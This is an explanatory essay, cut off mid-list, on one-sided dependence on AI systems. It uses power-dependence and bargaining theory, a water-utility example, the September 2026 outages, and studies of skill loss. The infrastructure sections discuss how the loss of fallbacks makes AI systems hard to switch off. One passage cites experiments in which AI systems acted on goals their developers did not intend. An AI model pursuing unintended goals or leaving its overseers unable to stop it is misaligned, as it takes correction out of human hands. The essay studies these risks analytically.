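# One-sided dependence on AI systems and how mutual dependence could be kept balanced

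## What makes dependence between people and AI systems one-sided?

One party depends on another to the extent that it would be worse off if the other stopped cooperating, even after turning to its best alternative. A firm that can quickly replace a supplier hardly depends on that supplier, however much it buys. Dependence is mutual when both parties would lose from a break, and mutual dependence is balanced when their losses would be similar. When one party would lose far more than the other, the dependence is one-sided, or asymmetric.

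People, firms and governments now rely on AI for work they can no longer easily do without it. Meanwhile, AI systems and the companies that run them may come to need people less. Economists, political scientists and AI safety researchers have begun to write about this combination, mostly using concepts that sociologists and economists developed decades ago for other purposes.

One example of such dependence came on 12 June 2026, when the American developer Anthropic disabled its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US Commerce Department barred it from supplying them to any foreign national (Fortune, 2026). The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it cut off everybody. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.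 They had little of similar importance to withhold from Anthropic in return. However, the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. A typical customer therefore lost the difference in capability between the best model and the next best, which may have been small for ordinary office work.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The usual starting point is a short theory by the sociologist Richard Emerson. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, complained that social scientists treated power as something a person or group simply has. But X may dominate Y and defer to Z, so "X has power" means nothing until one adds over whom. Emerson therefore began with dependence. B depends on A more, the more B cares about goals that A can help or hinder, and less, the more easily B can reach those goals elsewhere. The costs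 of going elsewhere count too, so a rival supplier who needs a year to install a system is only a partial alternative. A's power over B is the amount of resistance on B's side that A could overcome, and Emerson's premise is an equation:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The same holds with the letters swapped. Emerson calls the difference between the two quantities A's power advantage.

Power in this sense exists even when no one uses it, so a vendor may have a great deal of power over a customer it has never threatened. Power that arises in one domain can also be used in another. In Emerson's example, one person depends on another for love and respect, so the other can draw them into crime. Similarly, a vendor whose customer cannot leave could ask for a higher price, the customer's data, or a contract without audits. Balancing dependence does not remove this power. When two parties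 badly need each other, each has a great deal of power over the other, and the only reason neither dominates is that their power is equal.

Two sides can need each other even when one has much more power. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, describes how news publishers' content and legitimacy help sustain the platforms of large technology companies. The publishers already relied on those platforms to reach readers and earn money, and they increasingly rely on them for production tools too. Both sides would lose if the relationship ended, but a small group of companies supplies much of the industry, and these companies could presumably do without any one publisher much more easily than it could do without them.

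A balanced relationship can become one-sided when one party gains an alternative to the other. Emerson illustrates this with two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmates and take turns. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. B is as good a playmate as before, but A now has another, and Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate. When an employer acquires an AI system that can do part of its staff's work, the employer is in A's position and the system is in C's. The staff have the same skills and need for wages as before, but the employer now has an alternative for some of their work.

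The dependent side can also lose alternatives, sometimes because of the relationship itself. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) apply Emerson's theory to AI assistants that store years of a user's history. If the user cannot take that history to another provider, every month of use makes leaving harder, because a new assistant would start without it. Dorri and Zwick offer propositions for others to test and do not measure how large this effect is.

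Emerson thought lopsided relationships unstable, since the stronger party tends to use its advantage and the weaker party then looks for relief. Some relief leaves the structure as it was. The weaker party may simply learn not to mind a demand, which Emerson calls cost reduction, and it remains just as exposed to the next one. Real rebalancing has to change somebody's dependence, and Emerson finds four ways of doing that:

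- The weaker party comes to want the thing less. A city might decide to leave some of its services unautomated.
- The weaker party finds other suppliers.
- The weaker party gives the stronger one something that it comes to value. Emerson had status chiefly in mind, because prestige costs the giver little and many recipients prize it.
- Weaker parties form a coalition, so that the stronger party can no longer turn from one of them to another. Emerson reads Marx's call to the workers of the world as a call for exactly this.

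None of this guarantees a return to balance. Which of the four occurs depends on the circumstances, and Emerson expected people to want less when the other three were blocked.

### The cost of a break, at once and after adjusting

The economist Albert Hirschman developed a related idea about foreign trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), using Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in Central and Eastern Europe as his main example. The column *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* restates the book's core idea, the "influence effect". In this account, a dominant state structures its trade so that a disruption would hurt its partners more than itself, and can then extract concessions by threatening one. The threat works because the partners benefit from the trade and would lose those benefits if it were disrupted.

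Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a state uses trade to build up stocks and shifts its business to reliable partners. Eichengreen argues that countries respond this way when others try to influence them. Italy left China's Belt and Road investment programme in 2023 out of unease about financial dependence, and American export controls give China a reason to invest faster in its own technology. In Emerson's terms, these states are looking for other suppliers. Hirschman revisited the book critically three decades later in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978).

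In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity, the harm a break causes before anyone can adjust, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after adjustment. Two countries that import the same share of their oil are about equally sensitive to an embargo, but if only one can switch to domestic fields at moderate expense, the other is far more vulnerable. Lasting leverage comes from vulnerability, because a threat loses most of its force against someone who only has to hold out for a week. Keohane and Nye's 2025 essay *The End of the Long American Century* repeats the underlying point that asymmetry in an economic relationship empowers the less dependent side.

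In AI, a chokepoint is an input that others need and can get from only one supplier or one united group. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), the holder's power depends on market share, switching costs, inventories, and the time it takes to approve a substitute or build new capacity. Even if a rival chip is on sale, the buyer may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers before using it. A country that holds one chokepoint can still depend on other countries at other chokepoints.

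By this standard most states look vulnerable as well as sensitive. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI systems, and that the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. Few states can afford to build a substitute. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a partial substitute. In a British and American government assessment of July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step network intrusion, while the leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5. The gap is roughly what a state would have given up on that task, at that date, by falling back on the open model. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the danger to national cyber defence is still mostly in the future, since basic security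 failings account for most successful intrusions today.

### A contract renewal

An invented case makes the effect on terms visible. A water utility runs its pumps and treatment works with an AI control system from an outside vendor, and the contract is up for renewal. If the vendor withdrew the system, the utility would lose 2 million a day for the 90 days it needs to replace it, 180 million in all. The vendor would lose 5 million. The 2 million a day is the utility's sensitivity. It is vulnerable because the losses run on for 90 days even if it starts work on a replacement the first morning. (A working fallback would cut the 180 million, and the example assumes that there is none.)

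A party's disagreement point is the outcome it gets if no agreement is reached. Compared with renewal on the old terms, the utility's disagreement point is a loss of 180 million and the vendor's is a loss of 5 million. The utility is therefore better off accepting any price rise below 180 million than letting the contract lapse, while the vendor is better off cutting its price by up to 5 million than losing the customer.

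That leaves a wide range of possible prices. A standard way to pick one is John Nash's bargaining solution, which *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses to model bargaining between humans and AI. The solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points. If the price rises by t million over the life of the contract, the utility gains 180 − t and the vendor gains 5 + t, so the product (180 − t)(5 + t) is largest at t = 87.5.

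So the vendor collects another 87.5 million for the same service. This is half of the 175 million difference between the two sides' losses, and that difference is Emerson's power advantage expressed in money. If both sides had stood to lose 180 million, the price would not have changed. The split does not have to be even for the price to rise. Later versions of Nash's rule give more weight to the stronger negotiator, and in this example the price rises as long as the vendor has more than about 3 per cent of the total weight.

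A real vendor might well lose more than 5 million, because cutting off a city's water controls would alarm its other customers and bring in the regulator. A coalition of utilities could also raise the vendor's loss, but this helps its members only if losing all of them hurts the vendor disproportionately more than losing one. Suppose ten such utilities negotiate as one. Together they would lose 1.8 billion, and if the vendor's loss also multiplied by ten, to 50 million, each utility would still pay 87.5 million more. If the vendor would instead lose 400 million, say because it could no longer move its engineers to the remaining contracts, each utility would pay 70 million more. The improvement is modest while every member still needs 90 days to replace the system.

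The utility's disagreement point also differs from its pre-AI baseline, which is its position before it bought the system. Suppose it used to run a staffed control room, and the AI system at the old price leaves it 60 million better off over the life of a contract. When it signed the first contract, the baseline and the disagreement point were the same, because it could have declined at no cost. Since then the operators have retired and the control panels have gone. If the talks fail now, the utility ends up 120 million below its baseline (60 − 180). If they succeed at the Nash price, it still ends up 27.5 million below (60 − 87.5). It signs willingly because that leaves it 92.5 million better off than if the talks failed.

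Mohseni's argument about humanity as a whole rests on the same gap between disagreement point and baseline. Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point, so a peaceful deal that both sides accept can leave the weaker one worse off than if the two had never met. The gap is not inevitable. It would not exist if people could lose cooperation with AI and still have everything they had before it.

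### Who the other party is

"Dependence on AI" covers at least three relationships. The most familiar is between users and an AI provider, and the utility's contract is an example. People run the provider, which seeks revenue, and many of the remedies are commercial, such as rival vendors, data that customers can take with them, and joint purchasing.

Citizens and the institutions that use AI depend on each other. The households that drink the utility's water have no contract with the vendor, but they depend on the utility, and the utility depends on them for revenue. Governments and employers have likewise needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and staff. AI can upset this relationship by giving institutions an alternative to citizens, like the new child in Emerson's neighbourhood, even if citizens become no more dependent than before. Mohseni cites an argument by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit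 and coauthors that states and economies have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. On that view, a person's position can worsen even if they never use an AI system.

The remaining relationship is between humanity and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The important measure here is how much of their output these systems would lose without people. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) already counts AI as a holder of power beside states, enterprises and people, and finds that this power now lies mostly in shaping what people accept as fact and how they interpret it. Counting AI separately seems premature as a general description, since companies still decide how to train and deploy these systems. According to Mohseni, if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party is whoever controls it.

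None of this requires AI systems to be conscious. Mohseni infers preferences from behaviour, as economists infer what shoppers prefer from what they buy. In this sense, a system has a goal if it reliably acts to bring about some result, so a chess program has the goal of checkmate whether or not it experiences anything. Mohseni also cites experiments in which AI systems acted as if they had goals other than those their developers intended. Nor do the two sides have to negotiate explicitly, as long as each side's conduct affects how the other fares and the division of resources reflects how each would do if cooperation stopped.

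A remedy for one of these relationships can leave the others unchanged. A utility that runs an open-weight model on its own machines no longer depends on the vendor, but the households it serves have no more leverage over the utility than before. If the model acts on goals that nobody intended, owning the hardware does not change those goals.

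## How does AI in critical infrastructure become hard to switch off?

The water utility in the contract example had to accept a higher price because its operators had retired and its control panels were gone. No manager would choose that position in advance, but an organization that runs critical infrastructure (the power, water, transport, communications and payment systems that most other activity relies on) can reach it through a series of decisions that each save money and remove one way of working without the AI system.

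### How the alternatives disappear

At first the system only gives advice. Mail & Guardian's *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), an opinion piece in a South African newspaper, describes such a system for an electricity network. The system forecasts demand, flags anomalies, ranks maintenance jobs and recommends adjustments. Suppose the water utility buys something similar for its pumps. Its operators still set the pumps themselves, so if the system crashes they can work as they did before. But an engineer who used to make her own demand forecast will probably stop once the system's forecast is better, and then nobody at the utility will have an independent forecast to check it against.

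Next, the utility lets the system change pump settings by itself, starting with the routine changes that operators nearly always approve. Operators can still reverse a change, but they can no longer refuse it beforehand. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of how AI failures could spread, note that permission to act directly generally removes this chance to refuse, and that it can also change how fast the consequences arrive. Speed can also create dependence. If software adjusts the pumps every few seconds, the utility can keep less water in reserve, and a human crew may then be too slow to run the plant safely, even if the utility still employs all of them.

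By this time other parts of the utility have started to use the system's forecasts to buy electricity automatically, order chemicals and schedule repair crews. The old control program may still exist, but it does not produce those forecasts, so reinstalling it would no longer restore the old service.

Replacing the model with a rival's would not be easy either. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Todd Thiemann of the research firm Omdia lists what a firm may have to restore besides the model: prompts, configuration data, the reference documents the model draws on, and the accounts and credentials AI agents use to log in to other systems. Johnny Yu of IDC, another research firm, adds that, as far as he knows, logins and half-finished conversations cannot simply be moved to a different provider's model.

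The utility closes its manual control room because the room now costs money and brings no visible return. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) compares spare staff to backup generators, which look unproductive until someone needs them, and notes that markets often underfund such capacity. Its main example predates today's AI. Many American government systems still ran on COBOL, a programming language from before the internet, long after most introductory courses had stopped teaching it. When 24 million workers lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running.

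An occupation can also lose its workers before machines are ready to replace them, because students avoid training for work they expect to vanish and employers who think automation is close stop funding that training. RAND cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that the world should stop training radiologists. If medical schools had followed that advice, hospitals would probably be short of radiologists now, whether or not software could do the work.

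The steps can happen in a different order, and the early ones are easy to undo. An engineer can start making her own forecasts again within weeks. Rebuilding a crew takes much longer, because in many of these occupations people learn on the job and little of what they know is in any manual.

### Override without a fallback

An override is the ability to stop or overrule an AI system, while a fallback is a working way to continue the task once the system has stopped. The *Mail & Guardian* piece separates the two because an organisation can easily have an override and assume it therefore has a fallback. If operators no longer practise the task and procedures depend on automated analysis, switching the system off may only remove a capability everyone was relying on.

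Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same situation in terms of authority. An organisation may keep the legal right to stop a system and physical access to the machines, yet be unable to use either because it has no workable alternative to the system. In their account, the common argument that people can always pull the plug assumes that they can spot the danger in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard. Closing the manual control room undermines the third assumption, and connecting other systems to the AI's output undermines the second, since activity that the model has already set off elsewhere can continue after the model stops.

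Suppose the utility's managers suspect a fault in the control system that, if real, would eventually cause 1 billion in damage. Stopping the system would cost 2 million a day for 90 days, or 180 million, the same as a lapsed contract. Managers who want to minimise expected losses would stop it only if they put the chance of a real fault above 18 per cent. If the utility had kept a manual control room that held losses to 100,000 a day, the 90 days would cost 9 million, and the same managers would stop the system at any chance above 0.9 per cent. They have the same authority and means to stop the system in both cases, but the threshold is twenty times higher without the manual control room.

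The example is simplified. If engineers could settle the matter in a day, a halt would cost only 2 million and would be worth it at a chance of 0.2 per cent, so a missing fallback matters most for faults that take weeks to diagnose or repair. The utility could also halt only part of the system, for instance by removing its power to change settings but still using its forecasts. But managers may be more reluctant than the arithmetic implies, because customers will notice the effects of a shutdown at once, while the fault may never appear.

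A fallback also has to work under bad conditions. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI systems built to handle statistically familiar uncertainty struggle with cascading failures and other crises outside their training assumptions. Operators will therefore most likely need to overrule the system during a storm or a spreading blackout, when manual operation is hardest and trained staff are already busy. A drill in normal conditions would be weak evidence that they could manage in a crisis.

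### What AI does in infrastructure today

Much of the documented use of AI in critical infrastructure is still advisory. *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), by the policy organisation Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), collects examples and draws heavily on government reports. Energy companies use AI for predictive maintenance of the grid, to spot anomalies and to manage consumption. A 2024 Department of Energy report describes machine learning on data from sensors, meters and power plants as a long-standing practice, which generative AI is now extending to grid planning, permits and operations. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, according to a 2024 Treasury report, and also use it in trading and lending. In transport, according to ARI, the Department of Transportation uses machine learning to predict flight delays, which helps with planning but does not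 control any aircraft.

RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, a project with the British government's AI Security Institute, lists predictive maintenance, monitoring, demand forecasting and support for operational decisions as uses of AI in sectors such as energy and water. Some operators have let AI closer to the controls. OpenMined's *moving fast doesnt have to break things* describes uses by American infrastructure companies, including dashboards added to industrial control systems, real-time load management and groups of AI agents that support decisions. Managing load in real time leaves little time for a person to approve each step.

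Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) are more worried in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study published in December. In their view, AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and critical sectors increasingly rely on it for core operations. AI in turn depends on power, water and telecommunications. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They consider the stakes higher now. An AI failure at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert, whereas the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility may cut off power and water.

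Pendleton and colleagues predict that AI will gradually displace human labour, which would increase reliance on it and leave people fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course. They also expect the cost of changing direction to become prohibitive, so they want institutions to adopt their remedies soon. The parallel with the internet partly supports them, because utilities adopted it well before they understood its risks. It gives less support to the idea that adoption ends in disaster, because most utilities that went online have kept their services running.

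Others think the dependence is still shallow. Yu told ITPro that AI is usually an accelerator rather than a core component of the applications that use it, so after a disaster a firm should restore its critical services first. He was talking about businesses in general, and his point may not apply to a grid operator. No one can settle the disagreement sector by sector yet. RAND found limited information on where British infrastructure operators use AI and how much they depend on it, so it is building a way to monitor both.

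AI can also make infrastructure more reliable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in October 2024 that AI could bring more capable systems and better tools for detecting and responding to cyberattacks, but also new risks. The US Treasury announced that improved fraud detection, including machine learning, had prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. If a system prevents many small blackouts, people might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of a large one.

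Reliability does not reduce dependence on an AI system and may well increase it. As failures become rarer, staff get less practice with the fallback, and its budget becomes harder to defend. A utility could therefore have the most to lose from switching the system off when its service record is the best it has ever been.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, three rival AI services had outages within about 80 minutes of one another. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026), written during the event, noted that single outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down together. The times below are in Pacific time and come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage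 that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 6:30 | About 10:05 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 | Routing fixed at 8:17; all clear at 9:15 (ITPro) or 9:55 (Engadget) | A routing error |

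Anthropic's fault affected several of its newest models on its website, in its coding tool and in the programming interface that connects other companies' software to Claude. Grok's outage was the longest of the three, at 3 hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. OpenAI's status page recorded more errors after the routing fix. The tracking site Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, its largest count for that service in over a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*. Some people also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google never confirmed a general outage.

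People soon suspected a shared supplier. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were running normally. But SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to unnamed "compute partners" for the failure in Memphis. Earlier that year, Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis.

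Claude and Grok began to fail seven minutes apart, so the outages may be connected. But Claude recovered 49 minutes before Grok. Anthropic also uses computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it may have moved work to other sites, but its fault could equally have had nothing to do with Memphis. Anthropic had not said which when Engadget reported on the outages. No company has linked the three incidents, and no one has confirmed a common cause.

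Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways in which several services can fail together. In a common-mode failure, one weakness brings down all of them. In propagation, one service's failure helps cause another's. Common-mode failure is a danger wherever rivals share a supplier, and Anthropic's lease shows that they do, whatever happened on 3 September. A customer who paid for Claude and kept Grok in reserve would have contracts with two competing companies but might still depend on one building for part of both services. Customers would seldom know this, because AI providers do not usually tell them where a request runs. The coding tool Cursor is a plainer case from the same morning. It relies on models from several providers, and it blamed its problems on simultaneous trouble at Grok and Claude.

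One provider's failure could spread to others if its customers all switch to their backups at once, even though any one customer could have switched safely. Suppose three providers of equal size each keep 30 per cent spare capacity, and one fails. If its customers divide evenly between the other two, each of those has to handle 50 per cent more traffic, which is more than it can take.

Some users on the social network X suggested that this had happened to ChatGPT as people switched from Claude and Grok. That is only a hypothesis. The order of failures fits it, but OpenAI attributed the first failure to routing and fixed it at 8:17, while Claude and Grok were both still down. If their users had been the only cause, the failure would probably have lasted until those services came back. OpenAI's later errors have not been publicly explained in detail, and extra traffic could have contributed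 to them.

Xinhua and ITPro describe lost access to chat assistants and coding tools that morning, and neither reports a failure of power or water. This is limited evidence that infrastructure does not yet depend heavily on these services. The machine learning that a utility uses to predict pump failures may run on the utility's own computers, where an outage at a chatbot company would not affect it. The interruption also lasted only about three hours, so it tests sensitivity, in Keohane and Nye's sense, but reveals little about vulnerability.

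Official categories may miss such dependence. When Claude went down briefly in July 2026, the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) classed the event as a limited incident because it affected a commercial AI platform and not critical infrastructure. ARI objects that the United States has not designated AI as a critical infrastructure sector, although other sectors depend on models built by a handful of providers. American law defines critical infrastructure by how debilitating its loss would be. For an AI service, that depends on what its customers have built on it, which the provider's status page does not show.

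### What happens to output when access stops

Several studies have measured what people produce when an AI service suddenly becomes unavailable. The earliest used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of software developers' output, according to *Beyond Code* (2025). Less experienced developers did more and better work without the tool, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). But *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered the same firms. The people in these studies had used ChatGPT for only a few months, and the model was much weaker than today's.

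Outages provide similar evidence for financial markets. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 per cent below its average during these outages. That is a noticeable response to the loss of a product less than a year old, although a postponed trade does no obvious harm. Cheng told Lee that it would be "unwarranted" to fear a market shutdown from the outage of a single tool, because large institutions use several. This reasoning holds as long as the tools fail separately, but three of them failed at the same time on 3 September 2026.

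*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), the largest recent study, examines the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It tracked 297 developers who had used the model in the three days before the suspension and compared them with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 and had never used Fable 5. It measured the share of proposed code changes that a project accepted within seven days. Fable 5's share of the first group's proposals fell from 82 per cent to under 1 per cent, and most of the group switched to Opus 4.8.

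The developers' proposals were accepted at a rate only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the 19-day suspension. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the data are compatible with no effect. The developers also didn't slow down during the suspension, when they opened 5.0 proposals a day, compared with 4.8 before the model's release. When Fable 5 returned, they used it for only about a quarter of their proposals.

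Losing the best model therefore did these developers little harm, at least by this measure. But the measure could easily have missed a modest fall in quality, because in a sample that Hua checked, authors had accepted 95 per cent of the proposals themselves, mostly without anyone else's approval. Three days is also far too short for anyone to reorganise their work around a model. And the developers kept a close substitute throughout, so the study cannot show what they would have lost without any AI.

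In a much smaller experiment, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, to work for four days without any large language model and keep a diary. The participants put off some tasks, dropped others, and accepted lower standards in their reading and writing. They often underestimated how long a job would take without help, and one adjusted her schedule or worked overtime to cope. But some understood their work better or felt it was more their own, and two found that colleagues helped them more than the model had.

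The study cannot show how common such effects are, because it covered only ten people chosen for their heavy use, and it recorded their experiences rather than their output. Still, Emerson's theory would predict the contrast with Hua's result. The developers had another model available and barely noticed the change, while the diarists had to fall back on search engines, colleagues and their own abilities.

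Neither group did work that has to continue without a break. The Korean participants could postpone a task until the study ended, and some did, but control room operators cannot postpone running the pumps. One student told the researchers that she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not think she could.

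## Do people lose the ability to work without AI?

Decades before today's AI assistants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial plant takes away the practice its operators need when the automation fails. An experienced operator can bring the plant smoothly to a new level by hand with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the plant swing around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has spent a long time only watching the controls may perform like a novice, and will also struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

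When Bainbridge wrote, the people supervising automated plants had once run them by hand. She warned that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

Practised people who rely on AI can get worse at a task, and newcomers may never learn it. An expert who is out of practice may recover with a few weeks of work, but someone who never learned the task would have to start from the beginning. AI assistants also add a problem that control rooms in 1983 did not have, because people build up records and habits with one provider that they cannot easily take to another. They may be as skilled as ever and still find it hard to leave.

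### Doctors working without their AI

Colonoscopy offers some of the best evidence on skill loss, because doctors perform the same examination with and without AI. The AI marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before they began using AI and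 in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male, but the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, which suggests the doctors mostly missed less dangerous growths.

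Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have searched less carefully. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the AI was on.

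Pedersen and colleagues ran a trial in Norway and found no such loss. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results before and after AI were practically the same.

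The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the AI. Their measure also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, which doctors might be the first to miss. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it, and given the statistical uncertainty, their detection rate could still have fallen from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

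Some evidence suggests that doctors who regularly use AI do worse on days without it, but there is no good evidence yet that the loss lasts. Sánchez (2026) reviewed AI in medical diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concluded that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

Even a temporary loss of ability matters in an outage, because the AI disappears without warning and people have had no time to regain it. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the Polish result mainly concerns sensitivity, the harm before people adjust, while the Norwegian trial is closer to a test of vulnerability, the harm that remains afterward.

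### Learning a skill with AI help

Beginners have fewer skills to rely on without AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Anthropic that tested how well programmers learn a new tool with AI help. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used the programming language Python every week for at least a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone completed two coding tasks with Trio, some participants with an AI assistant and others without, and then took a quiz on what they had learned.

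Anthropic reported average scores of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the other group, so on average the participants with AI learned less. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code fails. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

How participants used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. InfoQ reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. However, participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn, so only the overall comparison between the groups has the strength of a randomised trial. The Decoder notes that the group without AI ran into more errors specific to Trio, which apparently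 helped them understand how it works, so an assistant that prevents those errors also removes some chances to learn.

The trial was small, and a quiz straight after a short task is weak evidence of what people know after a year on the job. Some of the AI group might have learned Trio later, when they had to maintain what they had built. But the result runs against Anthropic's commercial interest, since the company sells coding assistants.

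AI does not always get in the way of learning. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later work of six doctors who had trained either with AI or conventionally, and those trained with AI did better. Six doctors are too few to settle the question, but endoscopy might plausibly differ from coding because a trainee can still examine and remove a polyp herself after the system marks it, whereas a coding assistant can finish the whole task and the learner may never look closely at how.

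### Fewer juniors today, fewer experts later

AI could leave some beginners without a job to learn in, which is worse than learning badly at work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that if AI takes over the routine tasks that companies used to give to juniors, fewer people will learn from that work and become experts who can check AI later. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop."

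The simple version of their model treats expertise as a stock that practice fills and time drains:

yearly change in expertise = routine work + simulated practice − d × expertise

Here d is the fraction of expertise that people lose each year. The stock settles where gains and losses are equal, at (routine work + simulated practice) / d. The cost of checking a piece of AI work is

cost of checking = wage × delay before mistakes show / expertise

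A compiler reveals some coding errors within milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to show. Experts can often foresee problems, so more expertise lowers the cost of checking. Firms check a task only if checking costs less than they are willing to spend.

As an invented example, suppose people spend 40 per cent of their working time on routine tasks and none on simulated practice, and their expertise fades by 10 per cent a year. Their stock of expertise settles at 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. If AI cuts routine work to 10 per cent of their time, the stock eventually falls to 1 and checking takes four times the resources. Resources that used to cover tasks whose mistakes take up to four years to show now cover only those whose mistakes show within a year.

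Expertise declines slowly. It is down by only 7 per cent after a year, and half of the total decline takes about seven years. A firm that stopped hiring juniors would save on salaries at once and might not notice a shortage of experts until much later.

Catalini and colleagues derive the fall in expertise, the rising cost of checking, and the result that the share of AI work people can afford to check shrinks or at best stays the same. But these results follow almost directly from what they assume:

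- As AI can do more, people do less routine work.
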